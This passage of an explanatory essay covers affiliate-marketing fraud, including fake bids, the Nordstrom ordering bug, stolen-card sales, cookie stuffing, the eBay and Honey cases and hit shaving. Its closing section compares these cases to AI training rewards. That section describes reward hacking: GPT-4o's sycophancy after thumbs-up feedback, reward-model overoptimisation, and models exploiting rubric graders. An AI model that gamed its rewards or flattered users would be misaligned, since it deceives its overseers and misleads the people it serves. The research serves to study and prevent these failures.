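The rates later rose a long way. eBay's affiliate page listed payments of up to $45 for each active registration and up to 25 cents for each bid or immediate purchase. A registration counted as active if the new user bid or bought something within 30 days. A bid that someone else is certain to beat costs the bidder nothing, even though bids seem like a reasonable test of interest because the winner of an auction has agreed to buy the item.

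Members of reward sites quickly saw this. In *55 MyPoints for eBay*, BBRebozo (2003) told users of FlyerTalk, a forum for collectors of air miles, that the reward site MyPoints was giving members 5 points for clicking through to eBay and 50 for registering or placing a bid. BBRebozo advised people who had already registered to bid between one cent and a dollar on something that had just been listed and would clearly sell for much more.

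According to ClickZ, visitors from reward sites were soon bidding tens of thousands of dollars a month without meaning to buy anything. They were real people, like Rolling Stone's one-click wonders, and they did what eBay had said it would pay for. The reward sites' main expense was the points they awarded. When eBay found out, it removed these affiliates and told some of them that it would not pay. ClickZ's columnist thought eBay should pay, because its contract had not ruled out this kind of traffic and anybody in the trade could have predicted the result.

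In later terms for its Singapore site, eBay paid for winning bids, which are much more expensive to fake because the winner owes the price. But it kept the bonus for new users, who still had to place only one bid of any kind. For that part of the programme, eBay relied on choosing its affiliates more carefully. ClickZ's *eBay Tweaks Affiliate Agreement* says that eBay began to examine reward sites before they joined. Previously, it had investigated them only after something went wrong.

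### Orders that brought in no money

In 2008 the American department store Nordstrom barred two brothers, Andrew and Allen Chiu, from its online shop because they had claimed too many refunds for parcels they said had never arrived, but they kept trying to place orders. Both were members of FatWallet, a cashback site that earned commission from Nordstrom as an affiliate and passed part of it on to the customer.

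In January 2010 the brothers noticed that FatWallet was crediting them for orders that Nordstrom had blocked. Because of a programming error, Nordstrom still paid the commission on these orders, even though it shipped nothing and didn't charge the brothers' cards. Edelman and Brandi count 4,000 orders, worth about $23.7 million, over the next two years.

The average order was therefore worth about $5,900. Nordstrom paid FatWallet 7 per cent, according to the Dallas Observer, and the brothers received 3.5 per cent, or about $200 per order. If Nordstrom had charged their cards, they would have had to resell an average order for more than $5,700 to make a profit.

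Accounts differ on how much Nordstrom paid and how much of it went to the brothers. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Brothers Who Defrauded Nordstrom With On-Line Reward Scheme Plead Guilty* (2012), gives $1.4 million and more than $650,000, while Edelman and Brandi give about $2 million and $1.1 million. Edelman's *Affiliate Fraud Litigation Index* (2025), a list of court cases, traces the lower figures to the indictment and the higher ones to an FBI investigator. The investigator also found that the brothers had used 58 credit cards and 18 FatWallet accounts and collected their cashback in 787 cheques.

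Both men pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and Courthouse News reports that each received two years in prison. They also forfeited about $972,000, nearly all their savings, including money they had earned honestly. That was more than the scheme brought them, according to the indictment's figures. But a penalty deters a cheat only if he expects it, and the brothers had been paid hundreds of times before anybody stopped them.

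Nordstrom meant to pay for each sale, but its software paid for each order. Faking an order costs as little as faking a click, and in this case an order paid about two thousand times as much.

### Purchases with stolen cards

A cheat can also buy with somebody else's money. The journalist Brian Krebs looked into a wave of unexplained $49.95 charges for diet pills on people's credit cards (Krebs on Security, 2014). Damon McCoy, a computer scientist who studies affiliate programmes, guessed that dishonest affiliates were using stolen card numbers to generate sales and collect the commission. Krebs added in a comment that a stolen number usually cost a dollar or two and that many affiliate programmes paid 30 per cent.

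On a $49.95 sale, the cheat spends $2 to earn a commission of about $15. If the cheat risks no other penalty, the programme has to catch about 87 per cent of these orders before paying out to make the fraud unprofitable. The orders look valid at first because the card is real and the money arrives. The merchant loses that money when the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes it back, which is called a chargeback. A merchant with too many chargebacks can also lose the right to accept cards. Some programmes therefore hold commissions back for two weeks.

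SQLBackupAndFTP's *How we fell for an affiliate scam* describes a fraud against the company, which makes a program for backing up databases. It paid affiliates a 20 per cent commission. One affiliate signed up in September 2017 and by 27 October appeared to have referred 27 buyers. The company had sent him a few thousand dollars through PayPal before it noticed that several of the buyers were disputing their payments. The affiliate had bought the software himself with stolen cards.

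The cost in the inequality is what the cheat pays, which can be much less than the total cost of the fake. When a cheat makes a $50 purchase with a stolen card, the cheat pays only the $2 for the card number. The cardholder loses the $50 at first, but after a chargeback the loss usually falls on the merchant.

### How strongly to reward a report that can be faked

Economists have studied a more general form of this problem, called costly falsification. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) models a contract between two people, such as an insurer and a farmer. The insurer has a steady income and is indifferent to risk, while the farmer has an uncertain income and dislikes risk. If the farmer couldn't cheat, the best contract would have the insurer take every extra dollar in a good year and make up every missing dollar in a bad one. Both can see the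 harvest, but the farmer can falsify what they see at a cost, for instance by paying to hide some of the grain.

How much should the farmer's payment depend on the harvest that the insurer sees? Suppose that hiding a dollar's worth of grain costs 30 cents. If the contract takes 50 cents of each extra dollar, the farmer gains 20 cents by hiding it. If the contract takes 30 cents or less, he has no reason to hide anything. In general, let $t(x)$ be the payment when the visible harvest is $x$, and let $k$ be the cost of hiding one unit. The farmer has no reason to falsify if, for every smaller harvest $y$,

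$$t(x) - t(y) \le k\,(x - y)$$

The payment must not change faster than the cost of changing the report. The 30-cent example is the simplest case. Lacker and Weinberg allow a broad class of cost functions and find that the best contract without falsification has two parts. Over a range of low incomes, the payment is constant, so the farmer gains nothing by falsifying within that range. Above that range, the payment rises with reported income, but by less than a dollar for each additional dollar reported. The farmer therefore still bears some of the risk he wanted to avoid.

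An affiliate programme is a different kind of contract, but the same limit applies. To prevent fakes it can't detect, a merchant must pay no more for a click or sale than it costs to fake. If a click costs 0.3 cents to fake, the highest safe price is 0.3 cents, which few honest websites would accept. For sales, the limit depends on the resale value of the goods. If a coat resells for 70 per cent of its price, faking a purchase loses 30 per cent of the price, so any commission up to 30 per cent is safe. If a coin resells for 95 per cent of its price, the limit is 5 per cent, and an affiliate earning an 8 per cent commission can profit by buying coins from the merchant and reselling them.

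Lacker and Weinberg found, however, that the best contract may involve some falsification, because the weaker rewards needed to prevent it also have a cost. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) describes a later model, by Crocker and Slemrod, in which preventing all manipulation is far too expensive when small lies are cheap. The paper also finds that the best contract sometimes involves manipulation even when manipulating is expensive.

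A merchant can make more money by paying a higher commission and tolerating some fraud. Suppose it earns $12 before commission on each $50 order. At an 8 per cent commission, affiliates bring in 1,000 real orders and 20 fake ones, and each fake costs the merchant $14 in commission and postage. The merchant makes $8,000 on the real orders and loses $280 on the fakes, which leaves $7,720. At 2 per cent, nobody bothers to cheat, but affiliates also put in less effort and bring in only 400 orders. The merchant makes $11 on each, or $4,400 in total.

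All of this assumes that the merchant knows what a fake costs. Nordstrom did not know that its own software let someone place a $5,900 order for nothing more than a few minutes of typing. A merchant that sets an 8 per cent commission assuming that cheats must spend their own $50 also misjudges the cost to anyone with a stolen card. The commission would have to be below 4 per cent to make a $2 card number unprofitable on a single $50 order, and lower still if the number works more than once.

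## How did affiliates cheat once only sales were paid?

Once merchants paid only for sales, most cheats stopped inventing events and began claiming credit for real sales. Faking a purchase usually loses money, but if a customer is about to buy anyway, a cheat can earn the commission just by getting their affiliate cookie into the customer's browser beforehand. Edelman and Brandi write that affiliate fraud most often takes this form.

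The earlier test of when a fake pays needs one change to cover this. Let $p$ be the chance that a visitor buys from the merchant before the cookie expires, whatever the affiliate does. Planting a cookie is profitable on average when

$$(1 - q)\,p\,b > c + qF$$

As before, $b$ is the commission, $c$ the cost of the attempt, $q$ the chance of detection and $F$ the penalty. The chance $p$ that the visitor buys is usually small, but so is $c$, because the cheat only has to make a browser load one more page. Suppose 2 in 100 visitors to a website would buy a $50 item from a shop within a week, and the shop pays a $4 commission. Each planted cookie then earns 8 cents on average, nearly as much as the ten-cent clicks that affiliates could fake in 1999. The customer's card is genuine and the customer wants the goods, so the merchant sees no chargebacks that would reveal the fraud.

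### Four ways to claim a sale

The simplest method is cookie stuffing. The affiliate places its merchant link in a web page so that the browser loads it automatically, for example inside an invisible frame. When somebody opens the page for an unrelated reason, the merchant's server stores a cookie as if that person had clicked the link. If the person buys from the merchant before the cookie expires, often 7 to 30 days later, the affiliate earns a commission. The hidden clicks of 1999 used the same trick, but a cheat now has to wait for a purchase. The cheat doesn't need a popular website, and can hide the link in a banner advertisement or in a single dot in a forum comment.

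Adware is more selective. This advertising software runs on a person's computer and tracks which sites they visit. When they open a merchant's site, the software sends the browser through an affiliate's link and back to the same site. If they then buy something, the merchant owes the affiliate a commission on a customer who was already on its site. $p$ is much higher for these customers than for a random visitor to a web page.

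Typosquatting targets people who are already trying to reach a merchant's site. The affiliate registers a misspelling of the merchant's address, such as "expendia.com" for Expedia, and forwards anyone who types it through an affiliate link to the real site. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2017) describes a similar scheme that combines a brand name with another word. The address "jcpenneyoulet" led to the department store JCPenney with a tracking code attached, while "toysrusuk" took people looking for the toy shop Toys "R" Us to its competitor Target. The sites also set their own cookie to recognise returning visitors, and showed only a placeholder page to anyone who tried a second address in the same group, which made the scheme harder to investigate.

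Loyalty software offers users points or rebates for shopping with certain merchants. When a user goes directly to one of those merchants, the software automatically sends the browser through its own affiliate link. People often get the software bundled with an unrelated program they wanted. Edelman and Brandi note that the software often claims commission even when the user never registered for the rewards and so cannot receive any.

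Affiliate managers generally agree that adware and cookie stuffing are fraud, and standard contracts usually forbid both. They disagree about typosquatting and loyalty software. Some would gladly pay a modest commission to recover a customer who mistyped the address and might have given up or gone to a competitor. Others reply that most browsers would find the right site for free. Supporters of loyalty software say that customers value the points and might shop elsewhere without them. Critics doubt that customers who never visited the loyalty site would change shops over the points. Edelman and Brandi side with the critics because they think the merchants would have made these sales without paying a commission.

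### eBay's two best-paid affiliates

eBay was a good target for cookie stuffing because so many people already used it. In 2006 and 2007 it paid affiliates up to $35 for a new user who registered and placed at least one bid within 30 days of the referral. The commission on anything a referred user bought within seven days could reach roughly 12 per cent of the item's price. On a $50 purchase, that is about $6.

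Shawn Hogan founded an advertising network that placed banners on independent websites. According to the indictment, he altered the network's code so that a browser showing one of those websites also requested eBay's home page, purely to make eBay's server send a tracking cookie. The visitor did not click anything. If the visitor later bought something on eBay, or registered and placed a bid, Hogan received a commission.

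The indictment says that eBay paid Hogan more than $15 million over the two years, which made him its highest-paid affiliate. At a commission of $6 per purchase, that would be 2.5 million purchases. The indictment and eBay's own lawsuit allege that his referrals were worthless because the buyers would all have come to eBay anyway.

Brian Dunning, eBay's second-largest affiliate, spread hidden code by giving away two useful programs, according to *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. ProfileMaps showed people where the visitors to their MySpace profile lived, and WhoLinked showed website owners which sites linked to theirs. Anyone who installed either program on a page also installed Dunning's code, which gave the page's visitors an eBay cookie with his company's ID. He therefore reached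 visitors to websites he did not own, and the owners did not know they were helping him.

The indictments allege that both men tried to hide the scheme from eBay by not planting cookies in areas where they believed eBay, its affiliate network Commission Junction and their investigators worked. Hogan also admitted to the FBI that his code planted a cookie only once per IP address, so an investigator who reloaded a suspicious page would see nothing the second time. Dunning told the FBI that Hogan had offered to teach him, but Hogan told the FBI that Dunning had copied his approach. Dunning also said that he paid a 10 per cent fee to an account manager at Commission Junction for inside information, but the court records do not show whether this was true.

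Each man pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In May 2014 a judge sentenced Hogan to five months in prison and a $25,000 fine. Edelman and Brandi say he also received three months' probation, but MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud* reports three years of supervised release. That August, Dunning received 15 months in prison and three years of supervised release. The court ordered no restitution from him because he had already settled privately with eBay.

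Dunning's company earned about $5.2 million from eBay's American programme between May 2006 and June 2007, but for sentencing he and the prosecutors agreed that only $200,000 to $400,000 of it (4 to 8 per cent) came from the fraud. The figure was a compromise, as Dunning had reserved the right in his guilty plea to dispute the amount. Even so, it is far less than the allegation that the referrals were worthless would suggest. eBay could tell from its records which purchases followed one of Dunning's cookies, but not which buyers had clicked on an advertisement or would have stayed away without one.

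### How common was cookie stuffing?

Snyder and Kanich looked for cookie stuffing in the web traffic of a large American university during January and February 2014. They used the timing of each visit to guess whether the person had meant to click. Their program marked a referral as fraudulent if the browser had spent less than two seconds on the referring page, then less than two seconds on the merchant's site, and the referring site did not offer an encrypted connection. This simple rule agreed with human judgements 93.3 per cent of the time. Nearly all the activity concerned Amazon:

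| Seen at Amazon | Honest | Fraudulent | Fraudulent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate accounts | 2,268 | 1,396 | 38.1% |
| Referrals | 12,870 | 2,782 | 17.8% |
| Shopping carts credited to an affiliate | 781 | 174 | 18.2% |

Over a third of the accounts were stuffing cookies, but they received less than a fifth of the credit. At the domain registrar GoDaddy, 19 of the 24 affiliate accounts were stuffing cookies, and none of those 19 received any credit.

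These counts also imply that about six in every hundred fraudulent referrals to Amazon led to a credited cart, roughly the same rate as for honest referrals. So many people shop at Amazon that a cookie planted on a random visitor had a reasonable chance of earning credit for a cart within a day. Looking for affiliates whose visitors do nothing after they arrive, the best defence against fake clicks, would therefore not have exposed these cookie stuffers.

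The researchers looked for cases where a cheat's cookie had displaced an honest affiliate's and found none. So in this sample Amazon alone bore the cost, paying commissions on sales it would have made anyway.

The figures have several weaknesses. Snyder and Kanich could read only unencrypted traffic, so they counted items put in carts, including some that were never bought. They labelled an account fraudulent after a single suspicious referral, and one cheat could hold many accounts. They also had to leave out Commission Junction because they could not recognise a pattern in its links.

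*Affiliate Crookies* (Chachra, Savage and Voelker, 2015) also covered the networks. The researchers built a browser extension that recognised affiliate cookies and used it to visit hundreds of thousands of web addresses that cheats seemed likely to use. They found about 11,700 that stuffed cookies, more than 91 per cent of them by redirecting the browser. Most of the cookies arrived through an intermediate site that hid where the visitor had come from. Even so, the researchers called the fraud relatively scarce. Cheats targeted the large networks much more than programmes that merchants ran themselves.

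The two studies seem to disagree because they counted different things. Snyder and Kanich measured the share of active affiliates who cheated, while Chachra and colleagues measured how many suspicious addresses planted cookies. A few cheats with many accounts would raise the first figure without making the fraud common across the web. Neither study measured how much money merchants lost. That matters because, as Hogan's earnings show, one affiliate with a large enough network of websites could take more money than thousands of small cheats combined.

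Cheats also used browser extensions to reach large numbers of people. AdGuard's *Fake Ad Blockers 2* describes two extensions that copied the names of the popular ad blockers AdBlock and uBlock. The extensions had more than 1.6 million weekly users and stuffed cookies for over 300 websites. They stopped the suspicious activity as soon as a user opened the browser's developer tools.

### Honey and the last click

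The largest recent dispute concerns Honey, a free browser extension that looks for coupon codes at checkout. PayPal bought it for $4 billion in 2020. The Recorder (2026) reports that the allegations reached a wide audience in December 2024, when the YouTuber MegaLag posted a video accusing Honey of taking online influencers' commissions. A group of creators sued PayPal that month.

Their allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026). Suppose a viewer clicks a YouTuber's link to a shop, which stores a cookie with the YouTuber's ID. At checkout, Honey shows a pop-up. If the viewer interacts with it, Honey allegedly opens a hidden tab for a couple of seconds to load its own affiliate link, which replaces the YouTuber's ID with Honey's. When the viewer pays, PayPal gets the commission.

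The creators say Honey did this until at least December 2024, even when it had found no coupon and the shopper had only closed the pop-up. They also say it evaded the networks' "stand-down" rules, which bar extensions from seeking a click when another affiliate's ID is already present. Honey allegedly obeyed these rules only when it detected that the shopper was testing compliance. If so, the method resembles Hogan's alleged precautions around eBay's offices.

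PayPal disputes liability. It argued that any lost commissions result from last-click attribution, the industry's usual rule, which PayPal does not control. It also cited Dell's affiliate contract, which lets affiliates use approved advertising software, as evidence that an extension can earn the last click legitimately.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman initially dismissed the creators' case on 21 November 2025. The main problem was that the creators had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025). The judge also did not accept the creators' statistical simulation of their probable losses as a substitute for evidence about each plaintiff, according to *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* by the Performance Marketing Association (PMA), the affiliate industry's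 trade body.

In January 2026 the creators filed a new 101-page complaint that quoted their contracts, according to PPC Land's *Influencers strike back with detailed contracts showing Honey violated terms*. Dell's terms, for example, award the commission to the last link that a visitor uses to reach the site. The creators used such terms to argue that an extension that acts after the shopper has arrived has not referred anyone. On 22 June 2026 the judge found these claims plausible enough to proceed, but did not decide whether they are true.

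As of 29 July 2026, the affiliate lawsuit against PayPal over Honey had no settlement and no certified class, according to *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025, updated 2026). PMA gives a tentative trial date in late 2027. Capital One settled a similar suit with creators in September 2025 but denied liability. British shoppers who used Honey brought a separate case about the discounts it promised. A judge permanently dismissed it in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026). The shoppers have appealed, according to MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026).

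Other companies acted while the cases went on. In March 2025 Google tightened the policy of its Chrome Web Store, where most people get their extensions. An extension may now add an affiliate link only after the user takes a related action, and only if it gives the user a real benefit such as a discount. Rakuten Advertising, a large affiliate network, removed Honey in January 2026. In July 2026 the shopping start-up Phia also faced accusations of inserting its own IDs at the checkout. It blamed a software update and said it had fixed the fault.

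Google's policy deals with extensions that give the shopper nothing. It doesn't change last-click attribution, so an extension that finds a 50-cent coupon can still take the full commission. The coupon may deserve some credit if the shopper would otherwise have abandoned the cart. The tracking record contains only the order of the clicks, so it can't show whether the shopper would have bought without the coupon.

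### Would the customer have bought anyway?

A merchant can verify a sale by checking that the money has arrived, but it can't tell from any record whether the customer would have bought without the advertising. It can estimate the share of sales that the advertising caused across a large group of customers by withholding the advertising from some of them at random and comparing their purchases with those of the rest.

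eBay did this with its search advertising in 2012. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) describe the experiments in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. The first concerned people who typed "eBay" into a search engine and saw a paid advertisement for eBay above the free link to its site. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these advertisements on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept them on Google for comparison. It lost the paid clicks, but 99.5 per cent of that traffic arrived through the free links instead.

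Some affiliates buy search advertisements for a merchant's own name and send anyone who clicks them to the merchant through an affiliate link, a tactic that Edelman and Brandi call trademark bidding. Each resulting sale is real and follows a real click. But if those customers behave like eBay's, nearly all of them would have reached the merchant without the affiliate.

The second experiment tested advertisements shown when people searched for products, such as a guitar or a pair of shoes. eBay turned off its Google advertisements in about 30 per cent of US local market areas for 60 days, then compared sales there with sales in areas where the advertisements continued. Sales fell by less than 1 per cent in the areas without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

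The researchers estimated the advertisements' return on investment, which is the profit per dollar spent after deducting that dollar. Their best estimate was −63 per cent, meaning that each dollar brought back about 37 cents. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −124 to −3 per cent. It includes −100 per cent, the return if the advertisements had no effect, but excludes zero, the return at which they would have paid for themselves.

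The usual method, which compares sales with advertising spending without an experiment, gave a very different estimate, a return of more than 4,000 per cent. Even after adjusting for time and place, the estimate was over 1,600 per cent. People search for products when they are ready to buy, so clicks and purchases rise together even if the advertisements persuade nobody. An affiliate's sales report has the same flaw, since it counts every purchase that follows a click as a success.

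New customers and those who rarely used eBay bought more when they saw the advertisements. But frequent customers also clicked, and they accounted for most of the cost even though the advertisements did not change what they bought.

eBay's results may not apply to smaller companies. Nearly everybody in America had heard of eBay, and a search for its name brought up its free link immediately. Coviello, Gneezy and Goette ran a similar experiment with Edmunds.com, a car-shopping website, and found that it lost more than half of the paid traffic when it stopped advertising on its own name. The eBay experiments also measured only short-term sales, and they tested search advertisements rather than affiliates. A film blog may introduce customers to a shop they had never considered, and then a much larger share of its sales would be incremental.

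A merchant who knows that share can work out whether a programme makes money. Take the merchant from the previous section, who earns $12 before commission on a $50 order and pays $4 to the affiliate. If a share $i$ of the credited sales is incremental, the average gain per credited sale is

$$12i - 4$$

The programme loses money if fewer than a third of the credited sales are incremental. If half are incremental, the merchant gains an average of $2 per credited sale, and if one in ten are, it loses $2.80. If the allegations against Hogan were right, none of his were incremental, and eBay lost every commission it paid him. The merchant's accounts show the same orders and commissions in all these cases.

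Merchants cannot easily repeat eBay's experiment on each affiliate. eBay controlled where its own advertisements appeared, whereas a merchant can't hide a blogger's article from a random half of its readers. The merchant could suspend an affiliate for a month and watch total sales, but normal variation in sales would hide the effect of a small affiliate. The experiment therefore suits large affiliates best, such as coupon extensions, which could show their offers to some shoppers and not others, though they would have to agree to a test that might end their commissions.

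### When the merchant cheats

Payment per sale also lets merchants cheat. Affiliates cannot see the purchases, so a merchant can leave some unreported. The industry calls this hit shaving, a term that first referred to unreported clicks.

Affiliates paid per click had a reasonable defence against merchants who under-reported clicks. *Detecting Hit Shaving in Click-Through Payment Schemes* (Reiter, Anupam and Mayer, 1998) showed that an affiliate could program its page to send it one signal when a visitor clicked and another when the merchant's site responded. The count of first signals may be too high, because the merchant's server might have been down, and the count of second signals may be too low, because visitors sometimes close the page before the signal is sent. The true number lies between the two counts, so the affiliate can compare both with what the merchant reports.

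The researchers also designed receipts that a merchant could not later deny. These use a one-way function $f$, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The merchant chooses a secret number $s$, applies $f$ to it $k$ times, signs the result, $f^k(s)$, and gives it to the affiliate. For the $i$-th referral, the merchant gives the affiliate $f^{k-i}(s)$. Anyone can check this number by applying $f$ to it $i$ times and comparing the result with the signed one, but only the merchant could have supplied it. The latest receipt therefore proves that the merchant acknowledged at least $i$ referrals.

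A merchant could issue the same receipts for sales, but they would prove only the sales it chose to acknowledge. The affiliate can check click receipts against its own count of clicks, but it has no count of sales.

Anupam and colleagues suggested that affiliates test the merchant by clicking through their own links and buying something. If the merchant hides 5 per cent of sales at random, an affiliate should expect to find a missing one after about 20 test purchases. That is an average, and luck matters a good deal. The chance that at least one of $n$ purchases goes missing is

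$$1 - 0.95^n$$

With 20 purchases, the chance of detection is 64 per cent, so a merchant who shaves at that rate passes the test about one time in three. An affiliate needs 59 purchases to raise the chance of detection to 95 per cent.

A sale could also go missing by accident. In 1999 a merchant might lose track of which affiliate had sent a customer if the customer closed the browser and returned later, and Anupam and colleagues thought such accidents were more common than deliberate shaving. A tester would have to complete each purchase in one visit and repeat the test if a sale went missing.

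Testing can also cost more than it saves. Twenty test purchases at $50 each cost $1,000, while a merchant who hides 5 per cent of sales takes only $50 a month from an affiliate who should earn $1,000. Affiliates could split the expense by sharing their results. For expensive goods such as cars, testing is impractical, and Anupam and colleagues concluded that affiliates had to trust the merchant. A merchant who can recognise the testers can also evade detection by recording their purchases and hiding other people's.

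## Which AI training rewards resemble clicks, and which resemble sales?

In AI training, a user's thumbs-up most resembles a paid click, while a correct final answer or a checked proof most resembles a sale. The table below ranks eight rewards by how easily a response can get them without deserving them, starting with the easiest.

| Reward | What earns it | How to earn it without merit |
|---|---|---|
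| User's thumbs-up | A user presses a button | Flatter the user or agree with them |
| Human comparison | A person prefers it to another response | Look more convincing than the other response |
| Reward model's score | A model predicts that people would prefer it | Exaggerate features that usually go with good answers, such as length |
| Language model's rubric grade | A model marks each criterion on a list as met | Mention every item, however badly |
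| Unit tests | The code gives the expected outputs | Handle only the cases in the tests |
| Known answer | The final answer matches | Guess, or make errors that cancel out |
| Checked proof | A proof checker accepts every step | Prove a statement that differs from the real question |
| Result in the world | The thing works when somebody tries it | Get lucky |

The order is approximate, because carelessly written unit tests can be easier to satisfy than an attentive reader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that a checker's tendency to accept bad responses or reject good ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type.

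Their figures still fit the general pattern. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a rule that compared final answers accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4 per cent of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers. Unit tests did better than the language model on MBPP, a collection of short programming problems. The original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, and about half of those programs were actually correct.

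The number of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40 per cent of questions, and the model still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500, against 76 per cent with correct rewards. In another, a deliberate fault in the checker rewarded wrong answers containing "python". The trained model got 0.6 per cent of its answers right, against 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. Affiliate programmes have both kinds of error. A tracking system that loses sales at random costs every affiliate a little, whereas Nordstrom's mistake let anyone who found it collect money repeatedly.

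### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It did not say how much each change contributed.

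OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of responses and how much people used the model. It was a poor test for flattery because users who enjoyed being flattered would also have raised these figures. Similarly, a merchant who suspected that an affiliate's clicks were fraudulent would learn little by counting more clicks. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' ratings. It began restoring the old version on 28 April, four days after the release started.

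In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback. People usually rate a response just after reading it, before acting on its advice.

### Why a reward model is an easy target

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that an earlier model wrote, so it is most accurate on similar responses. Training the policy to score highly gradually makes its responses less like those in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. The policy will then write answers far longer than any in the comparisons, even though the extra length no longer helps.

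OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score and tracked how the gold reward changed.

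They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

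$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation undoes them. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The small model's score keeps rising past that point, so a developer who sees only that score cannot tell that quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

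Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any high score is then luck, so quality rises only half as fast as the score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

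Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which DeepSeek and others also use, did not improve the best gold reward for a given divergence from that policy. It acted like stopping training early, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

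Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra comparisons help. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they show that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises that ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The experiments used a much larger gold model than Gao and colleagues had, and the formula fitted the results well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. A developer can therefore make a reward model harder to exploit by collecting more comparisons, but each improvement takes many more than the last.

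Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither includes the mistakes that people make. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. They also warn that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do.

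### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. A language model, the grader, reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric looks harder to exploit than a single overall quality score, because the response has to do several specific things. Some evidence supports this. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist grader that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. But some criteria are easy to meet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical rubric that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can meet this criterion by ending every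 answer with the same disclaimer.

The most detailed test comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They did each training run twice, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

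Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected, weighting each by importance.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
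| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

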